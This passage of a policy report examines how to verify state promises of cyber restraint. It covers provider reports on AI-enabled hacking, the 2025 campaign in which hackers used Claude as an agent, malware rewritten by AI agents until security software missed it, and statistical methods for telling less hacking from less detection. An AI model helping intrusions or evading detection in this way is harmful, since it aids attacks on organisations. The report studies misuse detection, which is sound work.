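| The state privately hands over a list of the networks it holds | The list is incomplete | Considerable, if the other side can test it |

To see whether hackers have stopped using a password, defenders must know that it is stolen and leave it working. A company like Lumen that finds a victim will rightly warn it, and the victim will change the password, which protects the utility but ends the test. Few governments would leave a real waterworks exposed to measure this. They could instead build decoy utilities and let hackers steal the passwords before the promise takes effect. Continued logins after that date would be strong evidence that the hackers had not withdrawn. If the logins stopped, that would be weaker evidence of withdrawal,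 because an experienced group might have recognised the decoys.

A state's list of the networks it has penetrated is easier to test if defenders already know about some of its footholds and have kept quiet about them. Suppose that the state has access to 50 networks but lists only 30, and that defenders know of five of the 50. If the state chose which networks to leave out at random, the chance that all five appeared on the list would be only 7%. But a state that wanted to cheat would leave out its best-hidden footholds, which defenders are least likely to know about. A perfect match would then show only that the state had disclosed the access its rival already knew about.

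## Measuring the use of AI in state cyber operations

AI use in cyber operations is harder to detect than a foothold in a water utility, which a defender can locate on a specific machine. The model works on the attacker's side, and only its results reach the victim, as an email, a program or a series of logins. A government that wants another state to promise restraint in AI-enabled operations has to count those operations before and after the promise. Whether that is possible depends on how the hackers use AI and whose computers run the model.

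### Three levels of use

The table sorts state hackers' use of AI into three levels. A provider is a company that runs an AI model as an online service.

| Level | What the model does | What the victim might find | What only the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Researches targets, translates, drafts phishing emails | Almost nothing, since a fluent email proves nothing | The questions, and sometimes the names of the intended targets |
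| Tool-making | Writes malware, or rewrites it after security software catches it | Signs of AI in the code, if the hackers leave them in | The drafts and corrections |
| Agent-run attacks | Plans and carries out most steps while people choose targets and approve key decisions | Unusual speed, and many actions in parallel | How much of the work the model did, and where people stepped in |

The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that AI removes the clumsy grammar that used to give many phishing emails away. An AI provider can sometimes connect the questions hackers ask its model to an attack. Google saw a group it calls UNC6418 use Gemini, Google's model, to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts. Google could make this connection because it also runs a large security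 business, which few AI companies do.

Tool-making can leave more evidence. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists emojis used as status markers, chatty comments and overlong names as signs that a model wrote a piece of malware. In May 2026 Google reported on a criminal group's script for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped, partly because the script included an invented severity score, but it did not think the group had used Gemini. So investigators can sometimes recognise AI-written code without a provider's help. But hackers can remove these signs, and the signs also appear when hackers copy public code that someone else wrote with AI.

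An attack run by an AI agent can be noticeable as a whole even when no single step is. Italy's national incident-response team warned in November 2026 that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Defenders have to look at the timing and order of the actions and the amount of data moved.

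Operations that use AI to make tools or AI agents to run attacks usually count as AI-enabled. Whether to count operations that use AI only for assistance is a judgement call. Google wrote in February that language models had become essential to government-backed hackers for research and phishing. If reviewers counted such assistance, nearly every state operation would qualify.

### The campaign of September 2025

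In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It published the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The hackers built a system that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

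Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it described, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Victims could not have made this estimate, because their logs record what an intruder did but not whether a person or an AI chose each step. People had to check Claude's results because it reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

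In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that building the system took a lot of human work and that the campaign would have needed about ten people without it. The article also says the hackers breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic wrote that they had targeted roughly 30. A researcher who coded the case from the article would record several times too many victims.

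Outsiders could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical details, such as the attacker's tools and servers, that identify an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these details let other victims recognise that the same campaign hit them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with partners, but those partners would not include a Chinese negotiator. Anthropic's September 2026 report is more useful as evidence because it includes technical indicators for several cases.

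### What the companies reported in 2026

The 2025 campaign was exceptional at the time. In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that most malicious use of AI produced text, code or media, with people still choosing the targets, and that it had not seen hackers use agents on a large scale. Google's February tracker reported no breakthrough by state groups. By May, Google described AI use on an "industrial" scale and had seen a suspected Chinese group use AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

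Google titled its September edition "From Prompting to Autonomy" and its November edition "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". By the November edition, Google had found a system that exploited patched flaws without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information and spread through networks.

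Google draws on Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and its own research, which give it a wider view than most providers have. The trend in its reports is clear, but a reviewer cannot calculate a rate of AI use from case descriptions. If a Chinese group appeared in the May report but not in the November one, it might have stopped using AI, changed models or been left out because the new cases were more interesting.

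Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They therefore can't show what share of hacking involves AI, or what share of AI misuse comes from states.

The clearest case of state use is GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and stole email from at least eight. When security software caught their malware, AI agents modified it until it passed undetected. The hackers also tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi through at least three companies that run such networks. Microsoft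 had described this method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch, so the operation could be counted twice.

GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably worked in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations, and one of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage and notes that some of the material they collected fitted state intelligence priorities. But one operator was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and the group did its hands-on work against victims inside China. A reviewer would struggle to decide whether these were state hackers, and an agreement with a foreign government would not cover most of their intrusions.

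Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

- 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware.
- 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, a rough sign of agent-run or closely AI-guided attacks.
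- The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because it knew enough about what they did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score also adds points for intent and for the model's contribution even when nobody has found a victim, so a banned account does not necessarily mean that an intrusion took place. The published results do not separate states from criminals, and a fall in bans would not show that any particular government had held back.

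### What providers cannot see

Each provider sees only the activity on its own service. Anthropic acknowledged this limit when discussing the 2025 campaign, though it thought the same pattern probably applied to other companies' leading models. If a hacker used Claude to write a tool and Gemini to choose the targets, each company would see only part of the operation and might not recognise that it belonged to one.

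A provider may also mistake who is using its service. Anthropic describes a lone activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Some hackers buy such access from resellers. Users may also be mistaken about which provider they are using. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, including one from someone probably affiliated with the Chinese army. A state that thinks it has stopped using American services may therefore still be visible to one of them.

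A state can avoid this by hosting an open-weight model itself, and such models are already good enough for some attacks. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Hackers also do not seem to need the best models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, during the period covered by its September report.

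Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to stay hidden would have built its own tool rather than use Claude, and concluded that the hackers behind the 2025 campaign "did want to be seen". The hackers may instead have wanted the best tool available. But if Saade is right, the number of state cases that providers catch depends partly on how much the hackers mind being caught.

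Like security companies, providers decide what to publish and have products to sell. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the November findings together with a Google product that defends against such attacks.

AI has also made an attack's complexity less useful for filling such gaps. Investigators often took a complex attack as a sign that a state was responsible, because few others had the staff to carry one out. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation. The lone activist it described got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Guru and colleagues similarly found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an account holder's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. Reviewers can therefore no longer assume that governments were behind the most elaborate unattributed attacks run by AI agents.

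### How reported cases can halve without restraint

Suppose a state carries out 60 AI-enabled operations in a year, 48 of them through AI providers' services and 12 with models it hosts itself. If providers notice a quarter of the operations on their services and publish half of those, the public learns of 6 of the 60.

The table shows two possible second years, one in which the state moves half of its provider-based work to its own computers and one in which it halves its hacking.

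| | All operations | On providers' services | Self-hosted | Noticed by providers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Year 2, state moves to its own models | 60 | 24 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Year 2, state halves its hacking | 30 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The number of published cases falls from 6 to 3 either way. It would also be 3 if the state had moved to its own models and increased its total to 100 operations, with 24 still on providers' services.

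A state can mislead others without intending to. AI providers ban the accounts they catch, which gives the banned hackers an obvious reason to run a model on their own computers, although a state could also switch on purpose to earn a reward. A US proposal would have AI companies pool their evidence, but they would all still miss the same 36 operations. The two second years differ only on the victims' side, with 60 operations in one and 30 in the other.

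### Candidate indicators

| Indicator | What could look like restraint | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and bans reported by providers | Self-hosting, stolen accounts, or a provider publishing less | Showing that a state has used AI |
| Share of incidents with signs of AI | Cleaner code, or more incidents of other kinds | Following tool-making across all attackers |
| Speed and scale of intrusions | Agents working more slowly, or victims keeping fewer logs | Finding agent-run attacks, whichever model the hackers used |
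| Time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | Victims noticing attacks later | Judging how fast defenders must install fixes |
| Visible copies of AI attack tools | Attackers hiding their copies | Very little |

**Provider cases.** Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next one in September 2026. Counting cases by publication date would therefore show a ten-month gap that had nothing to do with what hackers were doing. Reviewers would have to sort cases by when the activity took place, which providers often give only as a range.

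Switzerland has published one of the few government counts of cyberattacks involving AI. On 26 November 2026, the head of its cybersecurity agency reported five confirmed attacks with AI agents, four of them successful, including two against critical infrastructure operators. Two days earlier, the agency had said that the agents got in every time. The Hacker News found no explanation for the change. Nobody knows who the attackers were, so the five attacks cannot be used to assess any particular state's restraint.

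American agencies have been vaguer. The FBI's December warning gave no number of incidents, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, reported "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from break-ins.

Governments outside the West can produce their own figures. *Гибридный заход* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, reports that in October 2026 the Russian security company F6 counted nine pro-state groups using AI to attack Russia. Moscow could bring F6's cases to a negotiation if Washington brought Anthropic's.

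The share of incidents with signs of AI also depends on the total number of incidents. If investigators find signs of AI in 10 of 50 incidents one year, and growth in ordinary crime raises the total to 100 the next year while the number with signs of AI stays at 10, the share falls from 20% to 10%.

**Speed and scale** are the most promising of the five measures, because victims can observe them without knowing which model the hackers used. Microsoft reported in October that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used an open-source AI tool called ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several attacks, the group went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike linked the same tool to a Chinese group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware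 at nine. Reviewers would have to choose between counting the organisations targeted and counting those where malware was planted before they could compare one year with the next.

But an intrusion's speed does not show that a state carried it out. Anthropic described criminals who went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, about as long as Storm-0940 took. Ordinary scripts can also be fast, and Beaumont's other complaint about the 2025 case was that existing tools could already do what Anthropic described. A reviewer who finds a three-hour intrusion has reason to suspect an agent, but still needs to establish who was responsible.

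**Time to exploitation.** AI should shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. But this interval depends on every attacker in the world, so one state's restraint would barely change it. The data are also ambiguous. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that at the start of November 2026 British officials described a surge in the number of flaws companies were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The first detected attack may also come well after the first real one, and some attacks begin before the announcement.

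A search of web data from June to late November 2026 found 8,427 publicly exposed control panels for ARTEX. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after ARTEX was removed from the main site that hosted it, so the removal did not stop people from running copies. The count does not show which governments use ARTEX, because security researchers also run it and a competent state unit would not leave its panel open to the internet.

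### Whether a promise about AI can be checked

These indicators can show that a state broke a promise not to use AI, but not that it kept one. If Russia had made such a promise, Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 would be good evidence of a breach. A lack of findings from Anthropic would not be enough to justify a reward, because Russia might have stopped, but it might also have moved to another provider or bought its own computers.

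A government could dispute whether it had broken a narrower ban on autonomous attacks. In the 2025 campaign, people picked the targets and approved the move to exploitation and the final theft of data, so a government could say that its hackers, not Claude, had been in charge. Negotiators could try to limit AI's share of the work, for example to half, but only the provider could estimate that share, and only for operations on its service.

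Checking a promise about targets and effects does not require knowing which AI model, if any, the hackers used. Hotels can discover that someone has altered their networks, and ministries can discover that someone has copied their mail. Many victims never notice an intrusion, but a change of model does not add a new gap in detection. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient while leaving their goals largely unchanged. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases, so a state could keep a promise about AI autonomy and still do great damage.

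The best argument for singling out AI is that agents let a small team attack hundreds of organisations at once. Negotiators could limit the scale of attacks directly, for example by banning break-ins at suppliers that give access to the networks of many customers, or by capping how many organisations of a protected kind a state may enter in a year. Checking a cap would still require a reliable count of the organisations entered, but victims could contribute to it.

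Provider reports would still be useful under such a promise, because an AI company may see a hacker preparing to enter a protected waterworks before its operators notice anything. Reviewers should treat such a report as evidence of a breach of the promise, but they should not count a year without reports in a state's favor.

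## Telling less hacking from less detection

A year with fewer reports raises the same doubt as a year with none, because the state may have hacked less or its victims may have noticed less. Four quantities determine how many of a state's operations become public:

**Published incidents = operations × detection rate × share attributed × share published**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state carries out 100 operations a quarter. Defenders detect 40% of them, investigators attribute half of those to the state, and someone publishes every attributed case. The public sees 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 20 incidents. The table shows four ways this count could fall to 10.

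| Invented quarter | Operations | Detected | Attributed | Published | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 40% | 50% | 100% | 20 |
| The state halves its hacking | 50 | 40% | 50% | 100% | 10 |
| Its hackers hide better | 100 | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10 |
| Companies withhold half their accusations | 100 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| All three shares slip by a fifth | 100 | 32% | 40% | 80% | 10 |

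The last row would give a reviewer the most trouble, because none of its three changes is large enough to attract attention. Real shares may also be much smaller than those in the table. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents of all kinds become public. A drop from 3% to 2% would cut the published count by a third.

Insurers have the same problem when they try to tell whether data breaches are becoming more common. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) calls the ratio of reported breaches to actual ones the "reporting propensity". This ratio can change abruptly. In Australia, breach notifications rose by 712% in the first year of compulsory reporting, compared with the previous year's voluntary scheme, but breaches themselves almost certainly did not increase eightfold.

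### How far luck can move a small count

Counts vary even when hacking and detection both stay the same. A reviewer can use a binomial test to check whether a drop is bigger than chance would explain. Suppose a state had 20 incidents in one period and 10 in the next period of the same length. If nothing changed, each of the 30 incidents was equally likely to occur in either period, and the chance that 10 or fewer would occur in the second is 0.049, or about one in 20. This test is one-sided because it counts only drops and ignores equally large rises.

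| Incidents before | Incidents after | Chance of so large a fall if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.007 |

Researchers often use 0.05 as the cut-off for the probability that luck alone would produce a fall this large, although a government deciding on a reward might reasonably choose another. At 0.05, a halving takes a full year to show in a state with 20 incidents a year. After six months the reviewer would be comparing 10 incidents with five, and luck would produce a fall that large about one time in seven. A longer baseline helps a little. If the state had 20 incidents in each of the three years before its promise, the probability drops to 0.022 for a year with 10 incidents, but is still 0.083 for six months with five.

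EuRepoC's 2025 figures list 34 Chinese operations worldwide, four of which targeted EU states. If the worldwide figure halved, a reviewer could rule out chance within a year. But even a fall from four to none in the EU would narrowly miss the cut-off for ruling out chance, so one year's data could not show that China had stopped hacking EU states.

A state that keeps its promise can also fail the test. If a state that averaged 20 incidents a year halved its hacking, the count after the promise might be 8 or 13 instead of 10, and the result would fall below 0.05 only about half the time. A result above 0.05 is therefore not evidence of bad faith.

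The coin-toss model assumes that incidents are independent, but hacking comes in bursts, since one flaw in popular software can lead to a dozen incidents in a week. Avanzi and colleagues found that the number of data breaches affecting fewer than 250 Indiana residents grew by an average of 20% a quarter from 2016 to mid-2020, with a standard deviation of 68 percentage points, so a fall by half from one quarter to the next would not have been unusual. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) uses the negative binomial distribution, which allows for this extra variation. If the variance is twice what the coin-toss model assumes, the probability for a fall from 20 to 10 roughly doubles to 0.1.

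Bursts of attacks are a particular problem when a government promises restraint during a crisis. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) measured website defacements and denial-of-service attacks after the Hamas-led assault on Israel. The attacks increased immediately and subsided within a few weeks, as they had after Russia invaded Ukraine. Low-level criminals carried them out, and state units may well behave differently. But a state that promised restraint at such a peak could be rewarded for a decline that would have happened anyway.

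A low probability makes luck an unlikely explanation for a fall, but it doesn't show whether the state hacked less or defenders detected less. For the fall from 20 to 10, the calculated probability is 0.049 whether the state halved its hacking or defenders' detection rate halved.

### Correcting for reports that have not arrived

The latest quarter nearly always looks quiet, because many of its incidents are not yet public. In the next table, also invented, each quarter's operations eventually lead to 20 public incidents. On average, 40% of these are public by the end of the quarter in which the operations began, 70% one quarter later, 90% two quarters later and 100% three quarters later. A reviewer looks at the data on 31 December.

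| Operations that began in | Public by 31 December | Share normally public by that age | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| April–June | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| July–September | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| October–December | 8 | 40% | 20 |

The raw counts fall by 60% over a year in which neither hacking nor detection changed. The reviewer corrects each count by dividing it by the share of incidents that are normally public at that age. If 40% are normally public, a count of 8 becomes 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. The shares come from quarters old enough that new reports about them have stopped arriving. The correction also magnifies chance variation. If six or ten incidents had been public instead of eight, the corrected figure would have been 15 or 25.

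Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, applied this method to a large collection of American incidents. The raw counts suggested that hacking was declining, but the corrected counts had been rising since 2016. They also tested the method by predicting, from what was public at the end of 2017, how many incidents would be public a year later. The predictions were close for the older months and too low for the recent ones. When they repeated the test a year later, most of the predictions were too high. Because the errors went in both directions, the method is better at exposing a false decline than at confirming a modest real one.

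A recent incident appears in the data only if somebody found it quickly, so averaging the delays of last year's known incidents makes delays look shorter than they are. Sangari and Dallal avoid this by estimating long delays from older incidents, but that works only if delays are stable, and they were not. In the part of their model that covers incidents that come to light fairly soon, the average delay rose from under 60 days before early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018.

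Changes in reporting delays can create false evidence of restraint. Avanzi and colleagues studied the breaches that companies must report to the attorneys general of eight American states. The share reported in the same quarter as the breach fell from over 30% in 2017 to under 15% in 2021. Suppose 20 breaches occurred in a quarter of 2021 and 15% of them, or three, were reported by the end of it. A reviewer who corrected for late reports using the 2017 share would estimate 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 breaches, half the true number. When Avanzi and colleagues allowed the delays to change over time, an apparent fall in breaches after 2020 became a rise.

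Hackers who learn to hide better lengthen the delay in the same way. Comparing two years' incident counts at the same age, as reviewers of a frozen dataset would, does not correct for this, because the second year's incidents would still take longer to surface. The only remedy is to wait and see whether late reports arrive. These sometimes come in a wave. Avanzi and colleagues found periods in which up to 25% of all breaches were reported in the fourth and fifth quarters after they happened.

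Late discovery is also much easier to correct for with data breaches than with quiet state operations. Of the January 2022 breaches in the data that Xu and colleagues used, five became public that month and 18 in February, and the total reached 91 by the end of the year. They left out breaches that took more than a year to become public, which suited their purpose of helping insurers set aside money for claims. The same rule would exclude all five discoveries of pre-positioned access described earlier, which took between 22 and 99 months. If only 2% of a state's footholds become public within a year, one public case would give an estimate of 50 footholds, and a second would double it to 100.

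The method also requires the start date of each operation, and *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* notes that reports often omit it. Avanzi and colleagues could use data from only eight of the 17 states that published breach data, because the other nine did not list the dates of the breaches.

### Estimating incidents that never become public

Delay correction covers incidents that will eventually become public. To estimate some of those that never will, reviewers can borrow a method biologists use to count animals. In the simplest version, described in the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*, researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then later take a second, independent sample and count the marked animals in it.

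The two samples can be lists of incidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security company lists 60 operations by a state and a government agency lists 50, with 30 on both lists. The company found 30 of the agency's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the state's operations, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The two lists name 80 different operations, so about 20 are on neither. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap gives the same total, 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls this formula the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

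For a reviewer, the overlap is useful because it responds differently to less hacking and to less detection.

| Invented lists | Company | Agency | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| After, if the state halves its operations | 30 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| After, if each list becomes half as likely to include an operation | 30 | 25 | 7 or 8 | 107 or 94 |

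Both lists halve whether hacking or detection has halved, so neither list alone can distinguish the two explanations. But if detection halved, an operation on one list is only half as likely to appear on the other, so the overlap shrinks to a quarter rather than a half. With lists a fifth as long, the reviewer would have to tell an overlap of three from one of one or two, and chance could easily hide the difference.

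The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, and lists of state hacking rarely are. If both compilers read the same news stories, or one copies from the other as CFR's staff did from the CSIS list, they will record many of the same operations. An overlap of 45 instead of 30 would give an estimate of 60 × 50 ÷ 45, or 67 operations, when the real total was 100. The estimate is also too low when some operations are easier to find than others. A hacked ministry is more likely than a hacked village waterworks to be on both lists, which increases the overlap. This would affect quiet state operations most, if Oppenheimer is right about which attacks go unreported.

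Other problems push the estimate up. A victim usually hires only one company to investigate, so the lists of two rival companies might share few victims even if together they covered nearly all of them. Failing to recognise the same incident on two lists has the same effect. Riedl and Runge tried and failed to match datasets by start date, and with no matches the formula would have divided by zero.

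Reviewers cannot settle these doubts by studying the lists more closely. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which uses the method to count the unrecorded actions of AI agents, points out that the method always needs an assumption that the data cannot test. A third list weakens this assumption because analysts can then allow for links between any two lists, but they must still assume that no further link involves all three.

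*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) used three lists of attacks on Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2022 to estimate how many attacks were missing from all three. The lists came from the police, a company that helps victims recover, and the websites where gangs publish data stolen from victims who refuse to pay. For large companies, the lists contained 57 attacks, and the researchers estimated that 81 more were missing (95% confidence interval 55 to 123). For small companies, the lists contained 332 attacks, and the researchers estimated that 2,373 more were missing (interval 1,273 to 7,057), a figure they judged unreliable.

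The choice of statistical model mattered more than those intervals suggest. In the draft of *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, allowing for one more link, between police reports and the gangs' websites, raised the estimated number of missing attacks on small companies to 11,978. Another model put it at 751. For large companies, the estimates ranged from 72 to 169. The researchers estimated that 1.3% of large companies were attacked each year. A national survey, whose results they consider close to their own, found that 4.0% reported an attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022, about two to three times as many. This was a favourable case for estimation, since victims of ransomware know they have been attacked.

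Hajizada and Moore's comparison of company filings with press reports found 20 attacks in the filings and 11 in the press, with five in both. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of 20 × 11 ÷ 5 = 44 attacks, compared with the 26 on record. The real total was probably higher still, because serious attacks are more likely than minor ones to appear in both sources.

No version of the method can count operations that had no chance of appearing on any list. Suppose a state carries out 100 operations that the company or the agency could find and another 50 that neither could. The estimate would be 100, but the real total would be 150. If the state then switched 40 of the 100 to techniques that neither could detect, the estimate would drop to 60 even though the state was hacking as much as before.

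### Comparing with other states and other targets

A reviewer can avoid estimating the detection rate by comparing the change in incidents attributed to the promising state with the change in a count that the promise should not affect. Suppose that incidents attributed to the promising state fall from 20 to 10, while those attributed to all other states fall from 60 to 45 (invented numbers). The others' total fell by a quarter without any promise, perhaps because security companies published less that year. If the promising state had followed the same trend, it would have had 15 incidents, so its promise might explain only the fall from 15 to 10. Allowing for the general decline also makes luck a better explanation, because it raises the chance of seeing as few as 10 incidents from 0.049 to about 0.2.

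Breach counts in different US states seem to have common causes. Avanzi and colleagues found that data breaches in California, Indiana, Maine and Montana followed very similar trends, and that most of the states they studied saw a sudden change in the first quarter of 2020. A reviewer looking at only one state could have attributed that change to a local policy. Researchers have also used related methods to judge policies. For example, Xu and colleagues mention work by Romanosky and others on how laws requiring companies to disclose breaches affected identity theft.

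Comparing states assumes that detection changed by the same proportion for all of them. This assumption fails if only the state that made the promise got better at hiding its hacking, or if companies stopped naming that state for fear of retaliation. Either would make a state that had not held back look restrained. The comparison also assumes that the other states' hacking stayed steady, which would not be true if two of them went to war.

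Comparing targets helps with the first of these problems. If a state promises to stay out of named waterworks, a reviewer can compare its intrusions there with its intrusions at similar utilities that the promise does not cover. The same hackers are involved in both, so if they had become stealthier, they would probably be harder to find at both. In each row of the table, intrusions at the protected utilities fall from 20 to 10 (invented figures).

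| Unprotected utilities | What probably happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 40 | The state is avoiding the protected utilities | Its hackers take more care at the protected ones |
| Fall from 40 to 20 | Detection fell, or the state hacked less everywhere | Defenders improved security at both |
| Rise from 40 to 50 | The state moved its operations | Unprotected utilities began to look harder |

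The difference between the two groups is larger in the last row than in the first, so a reviewer who looked only at that difference would credit the state with more restraint, even though the total is still 60 and the state has only changed targets. Something like this may have happened after China's 2015 promise to the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that in the first seven months of 2016 the Russian company Kaspersky saw Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple. Using Russian targets as the comparison group would have overstated the effect of the promise on American ones.

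Better monitoring can bias the comparison in the other direction. Utilities named in an agreement are likely to get more attention from their government and may install better security software, so they will find more of the intrusions that occur. If the state halved its intrusions at the protected sites while the sites became twice as good at detecting them, the count would not change and the state would get no credit for keeping its promise. Reviewers can correct for this only if they know how monitoring of those sites changed.

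The parties should also name the comparison group before the promise takes effect. Otherwise, each side could choose from dozens of states and industries afterwards and find one that supports its case.

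## What happened when restraint was measured before

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, but the two countries named no comparison group, baseline or dataset. Others still measured the result. The security company FireEye had records of Chinese intrusions from before and after the promise, and American prosecutors later described thefts that nobody had disclosed at the time. This case gives outsiders more evidence than any other about whether a state held back.

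### What the two presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Segal and Laskai point out in *A New Old Threat* that, because of this limit, the deal might not protect defence contractors or makers of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The word "knowingly" made it easier for Beijing to use contractors it could disown. The deal also did not cover secrets that bribed employees physically removed.

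The United States and China agreed that ministers would meet by the end of 2015, and twice a year after that, to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They also agreed to set up a hotline for urgent cases. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* says that the ministers met in December 2015 and June 2016, and that China's Ministry of Public Security reported the hotline was working by August. The meetings assessed cooperation between police forces and ministries, so a state could do well by answering every request promptly while its spies went on stealing designs.

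The text offered no reward, but China had much to lose. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Washington was ready to sanction state-owned companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit. Segal and Laskai write that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. China therefore got its main benefit, a summit without sanctions, on the day it made the promise, before anyone could check whether it would comply. Obama kept the threat of sanctions in reserve, and NDTV's *Obama Announces Understanding With China's Xi on Cyber Espionage* quotes him asking, "are words followed by actions?"

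### FireEye's count

In June 2016 FireEye published a review of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The review drew on FireEye's incident investigations, its monitoring service and data from its customers' devices. It found 262 intrusions from early 2013 on, of which 182 were against American organisations and the other 80 were spread over 25 countries.

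FireEye plotted these by month without printing the figures, so the numbers below are those that Segal and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) read off the chart.

| Date | Active intrusions | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 of the Chinese army |
| September 2013 | Just over 70, the peak | |
| Mid-2014 | Start of the decline | The United States had indicted five officers of Unit 61398 in May |
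| Start of September 2015 | About 10 | Obama and Xi made their promise on the 25th |
| May 2016 | Under 10 | FireEye published its study the next month |

Most of the fall in Chinese network intrusions came before Xi Jinping promised in September 2015 that China would not support the cyber theft of trade secrets. FireEye also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit to the United States that month, and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

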